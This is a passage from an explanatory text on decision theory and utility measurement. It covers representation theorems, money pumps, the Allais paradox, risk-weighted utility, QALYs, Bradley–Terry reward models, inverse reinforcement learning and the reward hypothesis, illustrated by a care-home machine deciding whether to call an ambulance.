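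We still have to show that these numbers can be averaged. Calling the ambulance is a lottery with a 0.2 chance of "fracture, ambulance" and a 0.8 chance of "needless trip". Independence lets us replace each outcome with the lottery she likes equally well. "Fracture, ambulance" becomes a 0.8 chance of the quiet night and "needless trip" becomes a 0.9 chance of it, with death otherwise in both cases. Her chance of the quiet night if she calls is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88. The same substitution turns waiting into a 0.84 chance of the quiet night. Both acts are now lotteries between the quiet night and death. She prefers the one with the better chance of the quiet night, which is calling.

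So the expected utility of an act is the chance of the best outcome in a lottery that she likes exactly as much as the act. The argument works for any finite number of outcomes, but it assumes that she treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equal to a single lottery with the same overall chances.

The scale is unique apart from its zero and its unit. Suppose another function v also represents her preferences by its plain average. She is indifferent between the trip and the 0.9 lottery, so

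v(trip) = 0.9 × v(quiet night) + 0.1 × v(death)

and the same reasoning applies to every other outcome. Once someone has chosen v for the quiet night and for death, all the other values follow. So v = au + b, where a is the distance between the two chosen ends and b is the value of death.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The lotteries in this proof have known chances, but the probability of a fall isn't given in advance. Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a person's preferences could reveal her probabilities as well as her utilities, though he never gave a full proof. Savage proved a result of this kind in 1954.

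Savage's method starts from bets. Suppose a nurse can win the same prize either if the resident has a fracture or if a card drawn from a full pack is a heart. If she would rather bet on the heart, she thinks the chance of a fracture is less than one in four. This inference works only if the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she bets on and the prize is equally good whichever event occurs, so Savage assumes both as axioms. He also adopts the sure-thing principle, which is similar to independence and says that when she compares two acts, she can ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Another axiom ensures that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, so that her comparisons can be turned into numerical probabilities. Anyone who satisfies all six of his axioms acts as if she maximised expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function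 that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies Savage's theorem to a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences. It gives the example of customer-service programs that can issue refunds.

Savage's theorem assumes that people have preferences over every possible act, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. An ambulance is worth more to a resident with a fracture, so the designer has to include the fracture in the description of the outcome. Some acts then assign "the ambulance arrives for her fracture" to a state in which she has no fracture, and it is hard to see how anyone could form a preference about that. The theorem's sure-thing principle is also plausible only if the states are independent of the acts, so the modeller must know something about the agent's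 beliefs before starting to measure them.

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids these problems by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The desirability of an act A is

Des(A) = Σ P(o | A) × Des(o)

where P(o | A) is the conditional probability that evidential decision theorists use. Jeffrey needs no impossible acts and no independence between acts and states. However, the matching theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved, doesn't generally give a unique probability function. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is as it should be, since we shouldn't expect preferences alone to determine beliefs. He recovers a unique function by adding conditions on the agent's judgments of what is more likely than what.

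### Money pumps

None of these theorems gives a reason to satisfy the axioms. The best-known attempt to supply one is the money-pump argument, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) introduces with a story about a corrupt dean. It is 1955, and you hold a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. You would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. You would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and you would prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges you $20 for each swap, so after three swaps you have your original contract back and have lost $60.

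If you knew all three offers in advance, you could do better by stopping at the assistant post, because you would see that taking the associate post would lead you to buy back the full professorship. Gustafsson's improved version works even on people with foresight. The dean now starts by asking for $20 to let you keep the full professorship with no more offers. If you refuse, he will offer the associate post. If you refuse that, he will offer the assistant post, and if you refuse that too, you keep the professorship for nothing.

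You can work out your choices by starting from the last offer. There you would take the assistant post, since you prefer it to the professorship. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave you with the assistant post, which you like less, so you would take the associate post. Refusing to pay at the start would then leave you with the associate post, which you like less than the professorship minus $20. So you pay $20 for a contract you already hold and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

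You might object that "the professorship, after paying for what I could have kept" is a different and worse outcome than "the professorship minus $20". Gustafsson replies that if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. That seems right, but the argument then depends on a view about what it is rational to care about.

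Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only a near-money pump, in which a person pays a fixed amount to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes. Paying may be foolish, but she was not certain to get the same outcome for free.

### Preferences with gaps

Many philosophers think that rationality does not require completeness. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference between them. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, but it might well not. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A behaviourist may object that you will have to choose one, but you could choose arbitrarily without being indifferent.

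Suppose the resident can only place the needless trip somewhere between 0.82 and 0.90. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. If the machine uses the whole range, calling scores between 0.816 and 0.88, and waiting scores 0.84, so neither act is better on every function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules for such cases. One permits any act that is best on at least one function, so the machine may do either. A more cautious rule picks the act with the highest minimum score, which here is waiting. Epistemicists hold that there is always a fact about which option is better and that we are merely uncertain about it. On their view, the machine could average over the possible values. If it treated them all as equally likely, the trip would get 0.86 and calling would score 0.848, so it should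 call.

In the money pump against gaps, you swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against your preferences, yet you end up with something worse than you started with. Thornley replies that you can follow a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, you keep the album. The policy never makes you act against a preference, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know which trades are coming. A program could follow it by recording the options it has turned down. If this reply works, it also weakens the other money pumps, because Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms assume completeness.

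### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous objection to independence in 1953. In his example, someone draws one of 100 tickets. You choose between S and R, and then separately between S′ and R′.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| S′ | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
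| R′ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer S to R and R′ to S′. No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of $0 at 0, and let a be the utility of $1 million and b the utility of $5 million. Preferring S to R requires

a > 0.89a + 0.1b, and so 0.11a > 0.1b.

Preferring R′ to S′ requires 0.1b > 0.11a. The table shows where independence fails. Within each pair, the 89 tickets give the same prize whichever option you choose, and without that column the two pairs are identical.

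Some defenders of independence think that people make a mistake here. Others, including Broome, describe the outcomes more finely. If you choose R and draw the losing ticket, you get nothing and also know that you threw away a certain million, so the outcome is "$0 and regret". With that description, the preferences are consistent with the axioms. This raises the same difficulty as the dean's contracts. If we can always explain away a violation by adding a feature to the outcome, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

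Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory of 2013 leaves the outcomes alone and changes the averaging. Put the utilities in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Start with the worst, which you are sure to get at least, and add each improvement with a weight that depends on your chance of getting it:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is the chance of getting at least uᵢ, and r is the person's risk function, which runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less. With r(p) = p², a = 0.5 and b = 1, S scores 0.5 and R about 0.495, while R′ scores 0.01 and S′ about 0.006, so the person chooses S over R and R′ over S′, as most people do.

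There are independent reasons to want such a theory. Suppose one person can't tolerate more than one cup of coffee, and another enjoys every cup equally but dislikes taking chances. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss for two cups or none. Expected utility theory has to give both a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, although only the first person values coffee that way. A theorem by Matthew Rabin makes the problem worse. Anyone who maximises expected utility and at every level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

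Buchak's theory also affects how we read the resident's answers. If her risk function is p², a lottery with chance q of the quiet night, and death otherwise, is worth q² to her. The woman who dreads hospitals is indifferent between the needless trip and a lottery with a 0.82 chance of the quiet night, so her utility for the trip is about 0.672. Her answers of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two fracture outcomes become 0.64 and 0.04. Calling then scores about 0.661 and waiting about 0.654, so the machine should call, whereas under expected utility the same three answers favored waiting. The indifference chances equal her utilities only if she has no special attitude to risk.

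The theory's main weakness appears when choices come one after another. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² prefers S to R, but the organiser will first reveal whether the ticket is one of the 89. If it isn't, she can take $1 million or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The million is then worth 0.5 to her and the gamble about 0.83, so she gambles and ends up with R. She might pay in advance to bind herself to S, or to avoid hearing about the ticket. Some theorists reply that she should stick to the plan she first thought best, but it is odd to call something her preference if she is supposed to choose against it. Buchak defends paying to avoid free information in some cases, arguing that what is best for forming beliefs can differ from what is best for getting what one wants. The best argument for independence is that it prevents these conflicts, though someone who cares a great deal about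 the worst case may be willing to accept them.

### Must an advanced machine maximise expected utility?

According to an argument inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, sufficiently capable machines will behave as expected-utility maximisers because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides this argument into three claims and rejects them all.

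The argument requires every violation of the axioms to be exploitable, but violations of continuity need not be. A machine that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, however small. It wouldn't necessarily be easy to exploit. If a swindler offered to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the machine would still have to assess whether he was lying and whether the money would do more elsewhere. Thornley adds that exploitation doesn't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, or Bolker and Jeffrey. The complete class theorem, which people also cite here, does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump succeeds if we only want to model how a machine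 behaves.

The argument also depends on advanced machines avoiding exploitation altogether. Many company boards continue to decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, even though voting can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has the same cyclic preferences as the dean's victim. Bales suggests that money pumps may be a minor danger in practice, partly because swindlers have easier methods, such as lying. Full consistency also has drawbacks, since exact maximisation is computationally intractable when a machine distinguishes enough states of the world. Bales concludes that training may push machines towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, which is a much weaker claim than the original.

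Finally, the claim that a machine maximises expected utility would have to be informative. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana most at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, in which case it is not being money-pumped. Any behaviour maximises expected utility under a utility function over whole histories of the world that assigns 1 to every history in which the machine does what it actually does, and 0 to the rest. Even a machine that called ambulances on odd dates and waited on even ones would maximise such a function.

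So the claim has content only if someone first restricts the utility function. Suppose the only outcomes are the four in the ambulance table, and the machine prefers an ambulance if there is a fracture and no ambulance if there isn't. Then if it calls an ambulance at a fracture probability of 0.2, it must also call one at 0.3, which an engineer can test. For advanced AI, Bales suggests looking for such restrictions in current training methods, or in a general tendency towards simple goals. But the argument was appealing because it seemed to let us predict a machine's behaviour without knowing much about its goals.

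### What a representation can't show

Even when an agent's choices fit the axioms, the theorem doesn't establish what the agent believes or wants. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remark that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer match his beliefs and desires. The claim that such a mind is impossible is psychological and needs its own evidence.

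Evidence suggests that people's preferences don't always satisfy the axioms. Many of us will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If we defined a person's beliefs and desires as whatever numbers the theorem produces, anyone who breaks the axioms would have neither. Everyone else would maximise expected utility by definition, so it would be pointless to advise anyone to do it.

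The probabilities aren't quite unique either. Savage's theorem guarantees that only one *probability* function fits the agent's preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that other functions also fit if we combine them with utilities by a different rule. For example, we can replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. The resident's 0.2 chance of a fracture becomes −0.75, and her 0.8 chance of no fracture becomes 3. These numbers are not probabilities, but they put events in the same order, and a machine that used them with a suitable rule would make the same choices.

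The philosopher Lyle Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the order of the probabilities is real. On his view, a person can think one thing more likely than another, but not much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we need the sizes as well. You would decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. You would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because the probabilities are so close. An engineer who has to correct the care-home machine also needs the sizes. The machine should call if the chance of a fracture is above 1/7, and a fracture can be less likely than not whether its chance is above or below that.

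## How could utility be defined so that a machine can measure it?

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility scale, but a care home that wants to use the scale still has to get numbers from its residents. An operational definition of utility sets out the steps that produce a number. For the care home it might read as follows:

A nurse asks a resident to compare having an outcome for certain with taking a gamble that ends in either a quiet night or death at home. The outcome's utility for her is the probability of a quiet night at which she is indifferent between the two. The nurse asks on three different days, and the machine uses the average answer.

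This fixes the anchors of the scale (the quiet night and death), the procedure, and whose values count (the resident's, not her doctor's or the public's). The designer still has to decide what each outcome covers, such as whether "fracture, ambulance" includes a month on a ward afterwards. If the man in the next room matters too, the designer needs a rule for combining his utilities with hers. The average also needs a margin of error, since she may give three different answers.

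Even one resident faces too many possible outcomes for a nurse to ask about each. A common shortcut is to describe outcomes by a few attributes, such as pain and place, then measure a utility for each attribute and add them up. Adding works only if she cares about the chances of each attribute separately. Suppose one coin toss leads either to home without pain or to hospital with pain, and another leads either to home with pain or to hospital without it. Both give an even chance of pain and an even chance of hospital. If she prefers the second toss because she can bear pain in her own bed, no sum of separate utilities can fit her preferences.

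### Ratings, gambles, years and money

The quickest method is a rating scale. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, Angyal, Lakatos and colleagues (2023) asked 312 Hungarian patients to place states of health on a line from 0, the worst health they could imagine, to 100, the best. Patients don't have to sacrifice anything to give a rating. But averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 40 to 50 matters as much as the step from 80 to 90, and nothing in the task makes patients use the line that way.

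The standard gamble applies the method in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to health. An interviewer looks for the probability at which a person is indifferent between living in a given health state for certain and taking a gamble whose best outcome is full health. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, people have difficulty with the probabilities and systematically violate the method's assumptions.

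The time trade-off replaces the gamble with a choice between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone is indifferent between ten years with frequent headaches and seven healthy years, so the utility of living with the headaches is 7/10 = 0.7. This calculation assumes that every year counts equally. If each year matters 5 per cent less to her than the one before, seven healthy years are worth about 75 per cent of ten, so the correct utility is about 0.75 and the original estimate was too low. Loss aversion, a tendency to count losses more heavily than gains, can make the estimate too high, because a person who hates giving up years will give up too few. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) starts from the suggestion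 that the estimates are too high overall.

Willingness to pay measures utility in money. The Hungarian patients stated how much they would pay each month to be free of their symptoms. These answers are useful for comparing costs and benefits, but a hundred euros matters less to a rich patient than to a poor one, so the same sum can represent very different amounts of suffering.

*Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out that in methods that involve a trade, a person's answer depends on how she feels about what she gives up as well as how she feels about her health. In the Hungarian survey, 23.4 per cent of patients refused to give up any life years in any of four tasks. It is unlikely that they all thought untreated coeliac disease was as good as full health.

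### Different numbers for the same state

The Hungarian patients valued three imaginary versions of their disease by three methods. The table gives the average answers.

| State | Rating (0–100) | Time trade-off | Payment for full health, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gluten-free diet | 85 | 0.91 | €648 |
| Loose gluten-free diet | 62 | 0.87 | €862 |
| No diet | 37 | 0.76 | €1,251 |

The three methods agree on the order but not on the relative sizes of the differences. Their different levels needn't matter, since the zero and unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, but the ratio between two differences should be the same on every scale. By the ratings, going from a strict diet to a loose one is 0.89 times as bad as going from a loose diet to none. By the payments it is 0.55 times as bad, and by the time trade-off 0.36 times. At most one of these ratios can be right, and the decision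 to call an ambulance depends on this kind of ratio.

Methods with the same anchors disagree too. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, analysed the answers of 97 students in Rotterdam who imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The mildest of three health states averaged 0.665 by time trade-off and 0.75 by standard gamble, and the worst averaged 0.39 and 0.518. Both methods put death at 0 and full health at 1, so the units can't explain the gap. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients gave every health state a lower value on a rating scale than in the standard gamble.

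Lipman and colleagues tried to explain the gap with prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose. People in this theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Someone who takes the needless ambulance trip as her reference point sees the quiet night as a gain of 1 − U and death as a loss of U, where U is the utility of the trip. If losses count λ times as much as gains, she is indifferent when

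p(1 − U) = λ(1 − p)U, and so U = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

The students' median λ was 2. At that value, a resident who is indifferent at p = 0.9 has a utility of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, for the trip. The same correction lowers her answers for the two fracture outcomes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.11. Calling then scores about 0.79 and waiting about 0.82, so the machine should wait, although calling scored higher with her uncorrected answers.

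The full correction also adjusts for people overweighting small chances and not valuing every year equally. When Lipman and colleagues applied it to each student, the averages for the mildest state fell to 0.492 and 0.506, and the two methods no longer differed significantly for any state. But the Dutch national tariff gives that state a value of 0.876, which is much further from the corrected figures than from the raw ones, so the agreement between the methods doesn't show that they are right. The correction also makes sense only if loss aversion distorts what the resident wants. If she really cares more about losses, it removes part of her preferences. Lipman and colleagues take no position on whether loss aversion is irrational.

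### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists have used such numbers for decades to compare treatments. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health. An analyst counts the QALYs in a life by multiplying the time spent in each health state by the utility of that state and adding up the results, so four years at a utility of 0.5 count as two QALYs. NICE (2026), which evaluates treatments for Britain's National Health Service, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

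The utilities often come from a questionnaire called EQ-5D. A patient reports her problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and the analyst looks up the utility of that combination in a table called a value set. Researchers build a value set by asking members of the public to value combinations of problems, so the utility reflects the public's judgment of how bad her health is rather than her own.

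*Quality of life after fragility fracture in the Russian Federation* reports that patients with a broken hip had an average utility of 0.73 before the fracture and −0.22 within two weeks of it, which is worse than death on this scale. The average rose to 0.39 at four months, 0.46 at a year and 0.64 at eighteen months. If we join these points with straight lines, starting at −0.22, a patient has about 0.59 QALYs in the first eighteen months. Without the fracture she would have had 0.73 × 1.5, or about 1.10, so she loses about half a QALY. If British patients recovered in the same way, NICE's threshold would justify spending roughly £13,000 to £18,000 to prevent one fracture, even before counting any later harm.

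People who imagine a broken hip can give very different answers. Salkeld, Cameron and colleagues (2000), in *Quality of life related to fear of falling and hip fracture*, used the time trade-off with 194 women aged 75 or over in Sydney, most of whom had never broken a hip. The average utility was 0.31 for a hip fracture followed by a return to independent living and 0.05 for one followed by a move to a nursing home. 80 per cent of the women said they would rather be dead than experience the second outcome. The two studies differ in country and method as well as in who answered, so they don't show that the women in Sydney were mistaken. But a machine that used their figures would treat the life of a care-home resident with a bad hip as worth almost nothing, though she might value it more highly herself.

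The averages also don't show how much the women differed. The middle half of their answers for the better outcome ran from 0 to 0.65, with a median of 0.13. A machine given only the average would use 0.31 for every woman.

The choice of whose values to use can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Most sighted people would give a low utility to a year of blindness. If an analyst uses their figure, saving a blind person's life produces fewer QALYs than saving the life of a sighted person of the same age. Value sets also change. In April 2026 NICE opened a consultation on a new British value set, with *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) as its evidence review. Adopting the new set would change QALY estimates even if no patient's health changed.

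### Utilities from noisy choices

Many people find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to name a probability or a number of years. If they sometimes change their minds, a random utility model can turn their choices into a scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of each option varies around its true utility and that she picks whichever seems better at the time. If the variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each option, the probability that she chooses A over B is

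P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a formula in 1952 that gives very similar results and is easier to compute:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

We get the utility gap from the choices by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. If a resident chooses A in 80 per cent of cases, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. In Thurstone's model, the same choices give a gap of about 1.19σ.

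Both models make testable predictions. If she also chooses B over C 80 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap between A and C is 2.77, which predicts that she will choose A over C about 94 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 95 per cent. Engineers use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models, networks that score outputs.

The scale reflects how reliably people choose, not how much they care. Almost everyone will choose $10 over $9, so the utility gap between them is large even though a dollar matters little. Similarly, a resident might choose the quiet night over the needless trip, and "fracture, ambulance" over "fracture, waited", each 99 per cent of the time. Both gaps would be ln 99, or about 4.6. The benefit of treating a fracture would then equal the harm of a needless trip, and the machine would call an ambulance only if the chance of a fracture was above one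 half.

A designer who averages such utilities over lotteries assumes that equal gaps, as measured by choice noise, are equal gaps in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The designer can test this assumption by including lotteries among the options. Averaging is justified if the fitted utility of an even chance of A or B is halfway between those of A and B, and other lotteries fit equally well. Otherwise, the comparisons provide only a ranking and a measure of how firm it is.

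### When choices run in circles

Suppose a resident usually chooses soup over pie, pie over fish, and fish over soup. No utilities fit this pattern. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a method for separating the part of her choices that utilities can explain from the part that forms a cycle.

Write m_ij for the margin by which she prefers option i to option j, such as the log odds of her choices. The method finds the utilities that minimise

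Σ w_ij (u_i − u_j − m_ij)²

where the sum runs over the pairs she has compared and w_ij is the number of times she compared i with j. This is ordinary least squares, so a computer can solve it quickly even for thousands of options.

If she compared each pair equally often and the margins are 3 for soup over pie, 2 for pie over fish and 1 for fish over soup, we can do it by hand. The margins around the circle add up to 6. If her preferences were consistent, they would add up to 0, because the circle starts and ends at soup's utility. We subtract a third of the total, or 2, from each margin, which leaves 1 for soup over pie, 0 for pie over fish and −1 for fish over soup. Utilities of 1 for soup and 0 for both pie and fish fit these margins exactly.

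The squared margins add up to 14, of which the circular part accounts for 12 and the utilities for only 2. A designer who kept only the utilities would serve her soup even though she usually prefers fish. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the leftover part with the ranking, to show how reliable the ranking is. They also separate circles of three options from longer ones, which can occur when people haven't compared every pair. If nearly all the inconsistency is in circles of three, the ranking may be trustworthy for options that are far apart in it but not for close neighbours. For example, gourmets might agree that truffles and caviar are better than hot dogs and pizza without agreeing on the order within either pair.

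Circular preferences can arise without any mistake, either because someone judges by several criteria or because the data come from a group whose members disagree. More data will reduce random errors, but it won't remove these circles.

### Inferring utility from behaviour

Asking questions takes time, and a resident with dementia may be unable to answer them. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate what someone wants from what she does. It searches for a reward function that would explain her behaviour, where a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each act in each situation.

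Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the first papers on the method in 2000, recognised that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For instance, if every act has a reward of zero, anything a person does is optimal. Watching her in enough different situations can resolve most of this ambiguity, provided she always chooses what is best for her.

But people make mistakes, which makes the problem much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

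A resident who always refuses to go to hospital may dislike hospitals and choose well, love hospitals and always choose the worst available option, or have no preferences and refuse by reflex. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so a machine can't tell them apart by watching her for longer. If it wrongly accepted the second, it might send her to hospital in the belief that she wants to go.

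Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A programmer can turn "dislikes hospitals and chooses well" into its opposite by putting one minus sign in front of the rewards and another in the planner, so both programs have nearly the same length. The reflex explanation has one of the shortest programs, since it needs little beyond a list of what she does.

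A realistic account would have to include her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. They argue that such detail makes the true account longer than the absurd ones. This claim is a conjecture with informal support, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The point about the two minus signs requires only a language that can express a double negation briefly.

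People do infer each other's preferences every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that they don't learn these assumptions from observation. A machine would need some of these assumptions too. The usual one is noisy rationality, which means that a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the option's utility. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

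Noisy rationality allows for random slips but not for repeated mistakes. If a woman refuses to go to hospital every time because she wrongly expects weeks on a ward, the machine will conclude that she hates even a short stay. Asking her how long she expects to stay would help it separate her belief from her preference. Her later regrets are also evidence, although using them assumes that she judges better afterwards than at the time. Researchers have modelled particular biases too, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred them along with people's preferences.

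### Adding people together

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program that computes Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains from its user's estimates, so it doesn't have to infer them. For each act and each person it affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three levels of likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone and recommends the act with the highest total.

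For the resident who has fallen, a user might enter the ambulance trip as somewhat displeasurable and very likely, which gives −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. Waiting with a fracture would be very displeasurable but not very likely, which gives −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so Jeremy would recommend waiting. Jeremy's scale stops at −2, so a night with a broken hip can be at most twice as bad as an uncomfortable trip. In the original table, the night with a broken hip is eight times as far below the quiet night as the trip is. If calling also made each of her two daughters somewhat likely to be somewhat pleased, the total for calling would rise by 0.5 twice, to 0.2, and Jeremy would recommend the ambulance.

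Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people can, given the same data. But because most ethicists reject the theory, which could permit killing one person to save five, they based their next program, MedEthEx, on duties. It scored acts by how much they satisfied or violated duties, including respect for a patient's autonomy, and learned how to weigh the duties from ethicists' verdicts.

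Jeremy treats one unit of pleasure as the same for everyone. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities give no reason to do that, because each person's unit is arbitrary. Harsanyi's theorem implies that overall goodness, if it meets his premises, has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are people's utilities and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive. The theorem establishes that such weights exist but doesn't determine them. A designer who sets them all to 1 has made a moral judgment about whose gains count for how much, and the judgment changes whenever someone changes the units.

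Normalisation means choosing the units by a rule, such as setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Suppose that calling an ambulance for the resident would wake the man in the next room. If both scales run from death to a quiet night, calling raises her expected utility by 0.04 and waking lowers his by 0.02, so calling is better overall. If the designer instead uses only the outcomes that are possible tonight, her scale runs from the untreated fracture to the quiet night, and her gain becomes 0.05. His scale runs from being woken to sleeping through, so his loss becomes 1, and the machine would not call, leaving her on the floor.

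Using death as everyone's zero avoids this absurdity but leaves a subtler problem, which *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* discusses. Someone may accept only a small risk of death to escape an illness because the illness is mild or because she is terrified of dying. Two residents might dislike the ambulance equally, yet one gives the trip 0.9 and the other, who fears death more, gives it 0.99. Adding up their utilities would give the second resident's discomfort a tenth of the weight of the first's. A rating scale puts everyone on the same range from 0 to 100, but then we have to assume that the top is equally good for everyone and the bottom equally bad. QALY calculations usually count a year of full health equally for all patients, which is much easier to defend as fair treatment than as a measurement of how much each patient gains.

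### How much error can the ambulance decision stand?

The machine's choice changes when the utility of the needless trip crosses 0.85, so an error that turns 0.9 into 0.82, or 0.82 into 0.9, reverses the decision.

Existing methods are often too coarse to rule out such an error. In the Hungarian survey, patients could give up time only in steps of six months out of ten years, so an answer near the threshold had to be 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90. At 0.85 the two acts tie. Salkeld and colleagues interviewed 36 of the women in their study again after three weeks and found correlations between 0.61 and 0.88 for the different states, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In the Rotterdam experiment, the average gap between the two methods was 0.085 even for the mildest state, which is larger than the distance from 0.82 to 0.9.

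The error matters because death is at the bottom of the scale. If the true utility is 0.9 and the machine uses 0.82, it waits and loses 0.04 of expected utility. By the resident's own standards, that loss is as bad as adding a 4 per cent chance of death to an otherwise quiet night.

Repeating the question reduces random error. Suppose her answers vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If her true utility is 0.9, a single answer falls below 0.85 about 16 per cent of the time, and the machine then waits when it should call. The average of four independent answers falls below 0.85 only about 2 per cent of the time. But if her true utility is 0.82 and the method adds 0.08 to every answer, repetition makes the wrong decision more likely. The machine should wait, but it calls 84 per cent of the time after one answer and 98 per cent after four.

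## Can a running total of rewards stand in for utility?

The methods so far measure the utility of a finished outcome. A machine that watches a resident all night makes many small choices, and the outcome is the whole night. Engineers usually give the machine a number called a reward after each step and train it to maximize the total, called the return, instead of measuring a utility for every possible night.

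Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that we can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the machine receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

They describe a night as a history, a sequence of steps. Each step is an observation and the act that follows it, such as seeing at 1 a.m. that the resident is in bed and going in to check on her. A goal is a set of preferences among lotteries over histories. A policy is a rule for choosing acts. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some step onwards, it always leads to the preferred lottery.

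### Rewards that depend on the whole history

If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. Someone whose preferences satisfy them has a utility u(h) for every history h, finished or not. The designer can then set the reward for each step to the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)
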